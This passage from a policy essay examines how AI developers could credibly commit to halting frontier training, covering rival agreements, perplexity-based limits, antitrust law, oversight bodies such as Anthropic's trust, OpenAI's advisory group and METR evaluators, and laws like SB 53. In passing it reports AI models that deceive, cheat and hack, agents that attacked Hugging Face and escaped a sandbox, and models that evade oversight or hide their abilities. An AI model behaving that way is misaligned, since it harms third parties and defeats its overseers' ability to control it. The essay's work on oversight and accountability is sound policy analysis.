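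| Chance of discovering a breach in time | How likely the rival must be to keep its promise |
|---|---|
| 33% | 100% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 67% | 25% |
| 80% | 12.5% |
| 90% | 5.6% |

Two companies that deeply distrust each other could therefore keep an agreement if each could see what the other was doing. If they couldn't, even two sincere companies might fail to keep one, because neither can observe the other's sincerity. A sincere developer might stop even when it would gain by cheating, but it gets a payoff of 0 if its rival is less scrupulous.

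The required probability of detection, q, rises with the value of continuing alone. If that value were 10 instead of 4, q would have to be at least 78%, and if it were 100, at least 98%. An agreement that works while the companies are making ordinary progress could fail as one of them nears a decisive breakthrough.

What the companies have agreed to stop also matters. An inspector who came on one random day each month would almost certainly catch a training run that lasted several months, but would catch a research agent's ten-day run only about a third of the time and a three-day run about a tenth of the time. A company usually gains less from a short run, but the Claude agents that worked on weak supervision got their result in only 800 combined hours.

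These payoffs are invented, and real developers have more than two choices and more than one rival. But the argument holds even if nobody is malicious, since both developers prefer a joint stop to a race.

### The proposals of 2026

In June 2026 Anthropic called for the industry to have a verifiable option to pause, but did not promise to use it. With such a plan, companies could set up ways to check on each other before anyone needed them. This is useful because a developer that already expects to win has little reason to let inspectors in.

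Amodei went further in his September essay, which proposes three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators ongoing access like that of an employee.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked AI progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed only to giving evaluators access. Amodei calls this the key step for verifying any promise about pace, and it would raise q in the game. He compares the evaluators to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks.

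Amodei thinks the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. Current models can deceive, cheat and hack, so he believes an extra year or two of studying them could greatly reduce the risk. He also fears that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over the entire internet.

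Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, reports that Sam Altman and Elon Musk both responded favourably to the proposal. Karpf questions whether the industry should regulate itself at all, and points out that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive proposed to slow it. Anthropic's lead doesn't make the proposal wrong, but it makes agreement harder, because a company that is behind may think a joint stop would keep it there. If that company valued a joint stop at 2 instead of 3, it would keep the agreement only if q were at least two thirds.

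The arrangement would eventually have to include developers in China, unless they were too far behind to overtake the others. In his November essay, Amodei argues that the United States should seek to coordinate with China on safety while keeping its controls on chip exports. Mowshowitz agrees that America has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. If they are right, American companies could slow down together without China's agreement until that advantage ran out.

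On 30 November Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, published their own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*. They want developers to agree on limits to how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people's abilities grew. A developer would have to show it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do.

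Altman and Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control over the future, and that every leading developer should be willing to say the same. They also argued that careful companies need shared rules to avoid falling behind, and that OpenAI's pause in September came at "a real competitive cost".

Both statements may be sincere, but Anthropic can't base its plans on OpenAI's sincerity. It would need to know where the limit was, who would check it and what would happen to a company that crossed it. As Constantin notes, the proposal contains none of this. The education researcher Stephen Downes (2026) is blunter in *People must remain in control of the future*, a short commentary on the post, where he calls the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That is too harsh for an opening offer, but any company could endorse the proposal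 today without changing its plans.

### Perplexity as a yardstick

Altman and Brockman suggested measuring progress by perplexity, as OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed the week before. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about what comes next in a text. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is, on average, as unsure as if it were choosing among ten equally likely continuations. The logarithm of perplexity is the pretraining loss.

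A limit on loss could make an agreement easier to check than a promise to have adequate safeguards. Developers can also track loss during pretraining, so they would know when they were approaching the limit. If they stopped there, they would still have a usable model, so they would lose less than if they abandoned the run. Unlike a limit on computing power, a limit on loss would also account for gains from more efficient training. A METR researcher quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) thinks a loss limit is better for this reason.

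On 4 December Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's loss curve and offered to work on shared measures. He values loss as a research tool, partly because it helps forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But he argues that a limit based on loss would miss much of what makes models capable, be easy to game, and push companies towards more reinforcement learning.

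OpenAI's models illustrate the first objection. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that GPT-4o and the later o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. Under a limit set at GPT-4o's loss, OpenAI could have built o3 without breaking any promise.

A limit might also change how companies train their models. If they couldn't lower the loss any further, they would try to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has alignment problems of its own. Lorica adds that they could use the time to find better training methods. They might then advance very quickly once the limit loosened.

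A perplexity limit would be easy to game because, unlike in ordinary benchmark cheating, companies would want their models to look worse. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, note that a company could surely build a very capable model without using the letter Z. Such a model would presumably be poor at predicting ordinary English. They still consider perplexity harder to game than a promise to write a convincing safety case, and they would support a limit as one part of a larger scheme.

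Pachocki had acknowledged that companies' scores are hard to compare. OpenAI, for example, measured 13 models on text from its own codebase, which its competitors don't have. A shared limit would need shared test material and someone other than the developer to run the test. Otherwise a rival couldn't detect a breach, and q would be close to zero.

The same figures suggest that any limit would need frequent revision. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) reports that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since February, roughly seven times as fast. If the companies set a limit 0.05 below the loss of their best current model, they would reach it in more than two years at the old rate and in less than four months at the new one. Four months is very little time to agree on safeguards,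 build them and have somebody check them.

It is encouraging that Pachocki published OpenAI's figures even though they gave competitors a clearer view of its progress, and that Anthropic responded with its own within about two weeks. Neither company had agreed to this in advance. However, a developer gives up much less by disclosing figures than by stopping a run, and each company chose what to disclose.

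### The antitrust obstacle

To meet these objections, an agreement would need a precise limit, a shared test and a penalty for breaking it. It would then look a lot like a cartel, and American antitrust law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to restrict what they produce. The two-firm game applies equally well to price-fixing, since companies that agree to hold back their products can each earn 3 instead of the 1 they would earn by competing, at their customers' expense.

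On 18 September 2026, within a week of Amodei's first essay, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They alleged that public support for slowing AI development by the companies' leaders amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026).

The subscribers may struggle to prove this, because courts usually want evidence of an actual agreement, and a favourable comment on a rival's essay is weak evidence. But the companies' lawyers will have noticed that the features that would make a promise credible would also help a plaintiff. Anthropic's Appendix A and OpenAI's competitor clause are safer in this respect because each company wrote its own and can change it alone, but this also means that rivals can't rely on them much.

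Amodei had acknowledged in the September essay that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support. He asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could discuss safety. Altman said that safety work need not wait for one. Altman is right about much of that work, since a company can publish its loss curve, admit evaluators or pause its own training without permission. A joint limit on how fast the companies advance is different, because it works only if each company gives something up in return for the others doing the same.

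In November the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, put a question to antitrust experts. Most of those who answered opposed a formal exemption from antitrust law but welcomed guidance from regulators, according to the Chamber's *AI & Antitrust* (2026). Their caution is reasonable, because an exemption wide enough to cover limits on new models could also protect an agreement to keep prices high, and a regulator would find it hard to tell whether developers had delayed a model for safety or for profit.

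Guidance from regulators would help companies discuss testing methods, security and incidents, because for those talks they mainly need to know that regulators won't object. It would help less with an agreement to slow down. Regulators can say how they will enforce the law, but their guidance doesn't bind the courts or stop customers from suing, as they did in September. Companies could reduce the risk by giving sensitive data to an independent evaluator instead of to each other, but they would still be agreeing to limit their own output. If a government imposed the same limit on all of them, they would have no agreement to defend in court.

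## Boards, trusts and outside evaluators with a say over stopping

A developer that can't safely agree on limits with its rivals can still let someone who gains less from continuing decide whether to stop. Drug companies have done part of this for decades, because a company that has spent hundreds of millions of dollars on a drug is a poor judge of whether its trial should continue.

### Data monitoring committees in clinical trials

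Many large drug trials have a data monitoring committee, a small group of doctors and statisticians with no financial interest in the result. The committee periodically compares the patients taking the drug with those in the control group. The company and the doctors running the trial normally don't see this comparison until the end.

The trial's statisticians set a stopping boundary beforehand, because a committee that looks at the data often enough will eventually see a striking difference by chance. Suppose a trial will end after 500 deaths and the committee looks after every 100. If the drug does nothing, a committee that stopped whenever the difference reached the usual 5% significance level would still have about a 14% chance of stopping because of a chance difference.

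The O'Brien–Fleming boundary, proposed in 1979, cuts that chance to about 5% by requiring much stronger evidence early on. Under this rule, the trial would stop once one group had at least 46 more deaths than the other. That would take a split of 73 to 27 at the first look, while 223 to 177 would be enough at the fourth.

The committee usually only advises. In its 2006 guidance, the US Food and Drug Administration treats these committees as advisers to a trial's sponsor, which makes the final decision. When the committee for a large American trial of oestrogen could not agree in late 2003 on whether to stop the trial, the National Institutes of Health, which was paying for it, stopped it.

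Advice alone can still lead a company to stop. In December 2006 the committee for a trial of Pfizer's heart drug torcetrapib counted 82 deaths among patients taking it and 51 in the comparison group, and recommended stopping. Pfizer abandoned the drug at once, although it had spent about $800 million on it. Committees generally need less evidence to stop a trial for harm than for benefit.

There is little systematic evidence on how often sponsors override such advice, because committees normally give it in confidence. A low override rate would also be hard to interpret. Sponsors may comply because a regulator will later ask why they didn't, and committees may soften advice they expect a sponsor to reject.

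Confidentiality also has limits. In March 2021 the committee for AstraZeneca's American vaccine trial told the company and US health officials that a press release seemed to rely on outdated data. One of the health agencies made the complaint public, and within days the company lowered its efficacy figure from 79% to 76%.

An AI developer could copy the written boundary and the independent committee, but it would find it much harder to stay ignorant of its own results, because it sees its model improve every day. A drug company that hasn't seen the interim data has no particular reason to want an exception, much like the principal in Guo's model, who doesn't know how promising the agent thinks the project is.

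### What changes when somebody else decides

In the earlier example, a rival's advance raised the value of a success to the developer from 40 to 70, so the developer wanted to continue the run a week past its deadline of day 11. An overseer with no customers to lose would still value a success at 40 and stop on day 11. If it also counted the harm to outsiders, it would stop on day 5.

An overseer can also be too cautious. If it counted the harm but valued a success at only 20, it would never let the project start. Even with a 50% chance that the project was good, a day of work would be worth 1, less than the 1.5 needed to justify it.

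An overseer can't hold a developer to its commitment if the developer can persuade it not to stop the run, or can replace it, which is why Dewatripont and Maskin wanted a third party that nobody could bribe. An overseer may also have the power to know what is happening and to tell others, but not the power to stop the work.

### Anthropic's board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust

Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of the policy, decide whether a risk report is adequate and whether development or deployment can go ahead. They then share their decision with the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees elect most of the board. According to *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026), the trustees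 are not allowed to hold Anthropic stock directly. They therefore gain less than shareholders do if the company continues.

Anthropic's trust has something close to a veto in one situation. Both the board and the trust must approve the risk report if a major role in the decision to go ahead is played by the argument that AI across the industry poses a high risk but Anthropic's own models add little to it.

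This power could matter a great deal, since it covers the case where a company continues because its rivals are continuing. But management largely controls whether it applies. A chief executive who wanted to avoid the vote could conclude that the overall risk was low. The old policy created the same incentive around capability thresholds. Anthropic also doesn't publish a risk report with each release, so the trust might be voting on a model that customers were already using. The policy doesn't specify what would happen to that model if the trust refused.

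Version 3.2, in April 2026, gave the trust three smaller powers. It can request an outside review of a risk report, it must approve the choice of reviewers, and Anthropic has to brief it regularly. These powers help the trust get information and outside opinions, but they don't let it stop anything.

An outside review may also come too late to affect the decision. Reviewers receive the report within a week of the board and trust receiving it, and Anthropic asks them to comment within 30 days, so their comments could arrive about five weeks after management has decided. The company says it will try to move towards finishing the review before the board and trust consider the report.

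The trust's strongest power is indirect. If it thought management reckless, it could elect directors who would overrule or replace the chief executive. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a LessWrong post by loops (2026), the board had seven seats in early October 2026, before the company went public. The trust could fill four of them, one of which was vacant. Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela Amodei, and an investors' representative held the other three.

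Because of that vacancy, the board could have split evenly, with the trust's three directors voting to halt a training run and the other three voting to continue. The chief executive would then have broken the tie. The trust could have prevented this by filling the seat, but only before the dispute.

The board only has to consult the trust before changing the policy, so the directors could abolish the trust's veto even if the trust objected, though the trust chose most of them.

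Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, set out who would control the company after the share sale. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that a single special share gives the seven co-founders 50.1% of the vote on general shareholder matters. The trust still elects most directors. Lichtenberg reports that the founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their equity, and can do so without losing their 50.1% vote.

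A promise by Anthropic to stop is more credible because new shareholders can't outvote the founders and force the company to continue. This gives no protection if the founders themselves want to continue. They might have reasons other than money, such as a belief that the world is safer with Anthropic leading AI development, and giving away equity would not change those reasons.

It is unclear how secure the trust is. When loops examined the company's charter, it gave other shareholders no way to override the trust, and the trust's special share could be converted into ordinary stock only with the trust's consent. But the trust agreement isn't public, and loops presumes that it lets some large majority of shareholders dissolve the trust. According to Lichtenberg, the trust's power has no end date but can be amended. To rely on the trust, outsiders need to know who can amend it and by what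 majority.

### OpenAI's chain of decisions

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group can only make recommendations to the chief executive. Its members serve one-year terms, and OpenAI's leadership chooses the chair and decides whether to reappoint members. Leadership might not reappoint a member who repeatedly recommended stopping runs.

The group is also supposed to recommend further actions that are as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk. This instruction is sensible for most problems, but it discourages the group from proposing a long halt.

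A drug trial's monitoring committee also usually only advises. But its members normally don't work for the drug company, and the company can't see the data behind their advice. OpenAI's group consists of the company's own leaders, who advise a chief executive with access to the same evidence. They may know more about the models than any outsider, but they probably gain from continuing too.

OpenAI's board can overrule the chief executive, and its Safety and Security Committee can demand reports. How much these powers matter depends on whether directors could use them without losing their jobs.

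The only real test of such a board's power came in November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. The dismissal was not about a safety halt. Nearly all the company's employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, its largest investor, and Altman was reinstated within five days. Three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board.

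In 2023, OpenAI's directors had the formal power and gained little from the company's commercial success. But they explained themselves poorly, and many employees were about to sell shares whose value depended on the company staying together. A board that ordered a long halt could also face a threat from staff to leave and do the research for a rival. It might do better if it could point to a written threshold and published evidence, neither of which OpenAI's directors had.

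### Evaluators inside Anthropic

In September 2026, Amodei promised outside evaluators employee-like access. They are supposed to check whether the company keeps to its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess both how it trains its models and the finished products. Their role doesn't include halting a run.

The case for such access is that outsiders used to test models mainly just before release. Apollo Research argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that this could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Some of the worst risks come from models that only a company's own staff use, and others depend on how well the company monitors its models. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it is preparing to become an embedded evaluator, but the argument is sound. Testing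 just before release also comes after most of the important decisions about whether to stop a research agent.

On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had begun independent evaluations with a team from METR. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also names the biosecurity organization SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators. Six METR employees have company equipment and desks, and can use internal tools with access similar to that of Anthropic's risk assessment teams, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). METR can publish its findings without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can require redactions in categories set beforehand, and it decides what falls into them.

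The older review terms were stricter on paper. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, disclose that Anthropic could have blocked publication of their review or removed any part of it, though it removed nothing. Two weeks later, when METR had deeper access, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, probably because the evaluators had seen more that was worth hiding. The evaluators understood the company better than before, but readers had to take more of their reasoning on trust.

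METR still had some protection, because it could state its main conclusions about risk freely, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and say whether its findings depended on the redacted material.

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, published a month before the team's arrival was announced, Gyges (2026) answers no, arguing that METR has too few staff, lacks real independence, and has no authority over Anthropic that Anthropic can't revoke. METR had acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of them. Gyges thinks the rules for accountants would force METR to withdraw.

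Anthropic's policy bars some conflicts of interest in formal reviews of its risk reports. Reviewers and their superiors must not have a financial interest in Anthropic, or a family relationship, romantic relationship or shared home with anyone there. The policy doesn't list friendships or shared offices.

An outside evaluator's dependence on access is harder to remove than a conflict of interest. METR acknowledges in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) that its work relies on good relationships with companies, and that this affected the design of its pilot assessment, which let participants leave silently. An evaluator that can lose its access may be candid about one report and still hesitate to call for a halt. However, METR had already said publicly in May that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion, and Anthropic later gave METR more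 access.

Gyges is right that METR can't stop Anthropic, but an evaluator's power to speak can sometimes be enough to deter a developer from breaking its promise. In the earlier example, a developer whose reputation was worth 4.5 could gain 2.3 by breaking a promise. It would keep the promise only if outsiders had at least a 51% chance of noticing a breach. Evaluators with access to the company's logs could easily raise the chance above that. But if the gain from continuing were 20, even certain exposure would not deter the developer, and somebody would need the power to stop it.

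### Who has the power to stop

The table compares these bodies with a drug trial's committee.

| Body | What it can know | Whom it can tell | Can it stop the work? | Who can change or remove it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug trial's monitoring committee | Interim results that the company can't see | Usually only the sponsor | No, it advises | The sponsor, which may have to explain itself to regulators |
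| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Briefings and risk reports | It can request a public or private outside review | Only through directors it elects, or by refusing certain risk reports | Trustees choose their successors, but others may be able to amend the trust |
| Anthropic's board | Risk reports, usually after management's decision | No published duty to tell the public | Yes, by overruling or replacing management | The trust, for most seats |
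| OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group | Test results and safeguards | OpenAI's leadership | No | OpenAI's leadership |
| OpenAI's board | Any report it demands | No published duty to tell the public | Yes, by reversing a decision | In 2023, pressure from staff and investors |
| METR's team at Anthropic | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk teams see | The public, subject to redactions | No | Anthropic |

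The people who see the research most closely have no power to stop it, and the boards with that power get most of their information from management. Anthropic could reduce this problem without giving METR a veto by letting the evaluators take urgent concerns directly to the trust. The trust would then know enough to press its directors to act without waiting for the next risk report.

### The case for keeping the decision inside

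A developer's own researchers know most about how its models behave, and outsiders don't yet have agreed methods to make up for that. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, warns that talk of auditing is premature because companies rarely make structured safety claims that anyone could verify or falsify. Nobody has a settled way to measure whether a powerful model might try to escape human control. While a clinical trial committee can count deaths and compare them with a stopping boundary, an AI committee would have to argue about what its evidence meant, and METR and Anthropic could reasonably disagree even with the same data.

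This is a reason to choose carefully who holds a veto, but only a weak reason to leave the decision to management. If the evidence is ambiguous, whoever decides will rely heavily on judgement, and a stake in the result does the most damage to decisions made that way.

A stronger argument against giving an outside body a say over stopping is that it may be slow. A committee that had to meet first could easily have taken longer than OpenAI's staff did to halt the model that escaped on 20 September. OpenAI's framework has a fast track for urgent cases, in which the advisory group's chair works directly with leadership, and an outside body would need something similar.

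The need for secrecy is a good reason to limit what overseers can tell the public, but a poor reason to deny them a vote. A leak of the evidence that Anthropic redacted might accelerate the race more than a halt would slow it. Still, drug companies give committees their most sensitive results, and Anthropic already lets METR's staff see what it won't publish.

Most of these objections apply to stopping a run, not to restarting it. A developer could let any senior engineer stop a run immediately and require an outside body's consent to restart it. Restarting is usually less urgent, and it is when the developer is most tempted to decide that its safeguards are good enough. OpenAI, for example, had three weeks between its first warning about Astra and the restart of its largest RL run.

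If resuming a run required outside consent, and each review took the 30 days that Anthropic allows its reviewers, a developer would lose a month after every serious alert, and staff might become reluctant to report problems. A time limit would help by letting the run resume after, say, ten days unless the reviewers objected in writing. A slow or indifferent reviewer then couldn't block the company indefinitely.

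Anthropic has gone further in principle by recommending in its policy that third parties ultimately decide which developers have to argue that their systems are safe, and whether those arguments are adequate. But the recommendation is for the whole industry, and Anthropic hasn't given anyone that authority over itself. To bind itself by granting the authority in a contract or its own policy, it would also have to give up the right to take it back. That wouldn't be necessary if a government conferred the authority.

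## Laws that hold developers to their published frameworks

California can now fine a large AI developer for breaking its safety framework. But the developer writes the framework, and the state lets it rewrite the parts it no longer wants to follow.

### What SB 53 requires

The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) requires some AI developers to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. This requirement and the law's other main duties apply to companies that took in more than $500 million in the previous year and have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the law in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026.

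The framework must cover ten topics, including how the developer sets capability thresholds, which safeguards it applies, and how it reviews them before releasing a model or using it extensively in-house. The topics don't include conditions for halting, so a developer could satisfy the law with a framework that has no halt clause.

The law defines a catastrophic risk as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of property damage. The incident must also involve a model helping someone make a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. This list does not include a sudden acceleration of AI research, so the law probably covers a promise to halt when AI doubles the pace of research only if the developer presents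 the promise as a way to manage one of the listed dangers.

The law covers models that a company uses only internally. The developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment it makes of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it sets. A research agent could start and finish many runs between reports, and the law gives the office no power to stop any of them. Late amendments made the summaries confidential, according to an analysis for the California Legislature.

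The same amendments cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million per violation. Only the state's attorney general can sue for it. Legislators also dropped a requirement that every large developer hire an independent auditor each year from 2030 to check whether it was following its framework, according to the bill history in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025).

Without auditors, the attorney general depends heavily on company staff to learn of a breach. The law protects employees who work on the risk of serious incidents if they report one, and it requires large developers to give them an anonymous way to report internally. This should make breaches easier to detect.

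The fine is small compared with the cost of a long halt. A company just big enough to fall under the law takes in about $1.4 million a day, so the largest fine for one violation equals roughly 18 hours of its revenue. The law doesn't specify whether each day of a breach counts as a separate violation. A lawsuit would also damage the company's reputation, which may deter it more than the fine.

The maximum fine of $1 million is large, however, compared with the cost of a single agent's run. The Claude agents that worked on weak supervision used about $18,000 of computing, and the maximum fine is about 55 times that amount. If a developer included a stopping rule for such runs in the framework it publishes under SB 53, and a breach was likely to be discovered, the fine might well be enough to make the developer keep the rule. But SB 53 doesn't require developers to include such a rule, and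 the prospect of a fine gives them a reason to leave it out.

### Rewriting the rule instead of breaking it

A developer that makes a "material modification" to its framework has to publish the new text, with a justification, within 30 days. The law doesn't define the term, as the law firm DLA Piper (2025) points out. It also doesn't require anyone to approve the change or find the justification convincing.

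Suppose a developer expects a model to trigger its halt clause on 1 March. It deletes the clause on 28 February, keeps training, and publishes the new text and its reasons on 30 March. It has complied with its framework throughout, even though the public version still contained the deleted clause for a month. Anthropic's policy is stricter and requires the company to publish a new version by the day it takes effect.

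The law changes how a developer prefers to avoid stopping a run. Suppose the developer gains 5 by continuing past the trigger and would lose 4 in trust by openly revising the rule. Without the law, it expects to lose 3 by quietly breaking the rule, so it does that. If the law raises that expected loss to 8, the developer revises the rule instead and still continues the run. Under the law, it would stop only if it would lose more than 5 by openly revising the rule.

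Requiring developers to publish a justification when they change a framework still benefits the public, because a government or rival relying on a promise learns that it has been dropped. The requirement may also deter a developer that would be embarrassed to explain a change. But developers that drop promises have often been willing to explain why. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause and gave detailed public reasons, so this requirement would not have stopped it.

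Legislators could let developers write their own frameworks but make those frameworks harder to revise. A law could, for instance, require six months' notice before a looser halt clause took effect, or limit the looser clause to models whose training had not begun.

### New York and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act is similar to California's law but does not take effect until 1 January 2027, under terms that Governor Kathy Hochul agreed with legislators when she signed it in December 2025. Large developers will then have to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 72 hours. The state's attorney general will be able to seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones.

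The version that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 went further. It would have banned a developer from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, even if the developer's own framework allowed it, and its fines were ten times as high. The governor's agreement removed the ban, which covered only release, so a company could still have used such a model in its laboratory.

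The European Union's rules are stricter. Its AI Act has imposed duties on the makers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2025. A code of practice published in July 2025 gives companies a way to show that they comply. Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined to sign in 2025, but companies that don't sign must still meet the Act's requirements by other means.

Companies that sign the code's safety chapter agree to continue developing, selling or using a model only if they find its risks acceptable. This is a kind of halt clause, and unlike the one in New York's earlier bill, it covers development. But each company sets its own criteria for what is acceptable. It can also revise them, again on condition that it discloses the change. Here it must give the new framework to the European Commission's AI Office within five business days of confirming it, and the Office can act on the change.

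The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. The maximum for a company with €20 billion in revenue is €600 million, enough to matter even for a large training run. The Commission can also require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model on the European market. It had held these powers for only four months by December 2026, so there is little evidence of how it would use them against a developer that relaxed its criteria just before a halt.

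Congress could override the state laws, and SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it. In June 2026 OpenAI proposed a federal framework that would write the rules of California, New York and Illinois into national law, according to a commentary by the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank. A comprehensive bill was before Congress in mid-November but had not passed.

### One document for the law and another for the promise

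OpenAI and Anthropic each have one document for regulators and another that sets out their own policy. OpenAI published its document for regulators, the Frontier Governance Framework, in May 2026. The company designates it as its framework under SB 53 and as the public summary of the framework that the European code requires. OpenAI's halt clause is in the Preparedness Framework, which remains the company's own policy and includes practices that go beyond the law.

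| | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Highest level for cyberattacks | Critical: finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help | Tier 3: almost the same definition |
| What happens there | OpenAI halts further development until it has specified its standards | OpenAI does not deploy the model while the remaining risk is unacceptable |
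| AI research | Halt for a superhuman research agent, or if a new generation takes a fifth of the time | Tiers for loss of control take account of self-improvement, but give no figure for the pace of research |
| Changes | Leadership decides, and the board can reverse it | The legal team oversees them, and a board committee sees material ones |

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* doesn't explicitly require a halt to development. Under the framework, a model with acceptable risk "may be approved for continued development and internal use", which suggests that OpenAI would not approve a model with unacceptable risk. The framework applies mainly to models that OpenAI has released, and to internal models only "in some cases", where they might get around human oversight.

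California might still be able to enforce some of the Preparedness Framework. The legal document refers readers to the framework for details of how OpenAI makes deployment decisions, and a court might treat those details as part of the legal document. SB 53 also forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements anywhere about how they manage catastrophic risk, but it exempts reasonable statements made in good faith. The ban would cover a company that never meant to keep its halt clause, but probably not one that meant to keep it and later changed its mind. Such a change of mind is the usual problem with a plan that isn't time-consistent.

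Anthropic supported SB 53, partly because the law would make companies "publicly accountable for the commitments" in their frameworks, with fines for breaking them. It then wrote a Frontier Compliance Framework to comply with the law. In its announcement, Anthropic lists the risks the framework covers as cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, and sabotage or loss of control by AI. The AI research threshold that Anthropic met in November 2026 and its conditional promises to delay are in a separate document, the Responsible Scaling Policy.

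In that policy, Anthropic says it wants to keep the policy focused on the most important measures and will use separate documents for legal duties that go further or differ. This is a fair reason, because if every ambitious promise could lead to a fine, a company's lawyers would advise it to promise less, and the public would lose whatever good the voluntary promises do. The laws also define risk in ways that don't always match the dangers a company most wants to address.

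Keeping promises to halt in a separate document from the legal framework has probably made little difference to revisions so far. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause 54 days after SB 53 took effect. Had the promise been in its legal framework, Anthropic could still have dropped it lawfully, because it published its reasons. Which document contains the promise matters more if a developer reaches a threshold and continues without changing the text. OpenAI could then face a fine for releasing a model against its legal framework, but if it ignored the halt clause in the other document, California would first have to argue that the clause was enforceable.

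xAI's promise to proceed with development only if it finds the risks acceptable may be easier for the state to enforce than OpenAI's halt clause, provided that xAI still uses the framework containing it to comply with California's law. The promise is also much vaguer, so a breach would be harder to prove.

### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

A developer that can reinterpret a rule may not need to break or rewrite it. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reports what may be the first public accusation under SB 53. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model.

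OpenAI had rated the model High for cybersecurity, the first of its models to reach that level. The Midas Project read the Preparedness Framework as requiring special safeguards at that level against a model that deceives people, sabotages safety research or hides its abilities. The group said OpenAI had released the model without those safeguards.

OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied with the law. It read the framework as requiring those safeguards only if a model could also work on its own for long periods, which it believed GPT-5.3-Codex could not do. OpenAI acknowledged that the wording was ambiguous, and had explained its reading in the safety report it published with the model. It also acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure this ability, so it had relied on indirect tests and the judgement of its experts, including the Safety Advisory Group.

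OpenAI's reading is plausible on safety grounds, because a model that can work alone for days has more opportunity to do harm unnoticed. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, did not find the wording ambiguous. The Midas Project argued that even if the wording was ambiguous, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release. This second objection is stronger, because a developer that waits to interpret a rule until a model is ready for sale already knows which interpretation would delay the model.

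Reinterpreting a rule can also be easier than revising it. A developer that changes the text has to justify the change within 30 days, but one that only says what the text has always meant can argue that it has changed nothing. A court could reject that reading, but only if the attorney general sued. The attorney general's office told Nolan that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation. As of early December 2026, there appears to have been no public finding or fine.

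If the same dispute arose today, OpenAI would have another defence, because it has since designated a different document as its legal framework.

### California's lawsuit over escaped agents

California did sue OpenAI later in the year, but mainly under much older laws. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report to the state that its models had broken into Hugging Face in July. The law generally requires a report only when somebody has been hurt, a catastrophe has occurred, or a model has deceived its developer in a dangerous way outside a test designed to bring out that behaviour.

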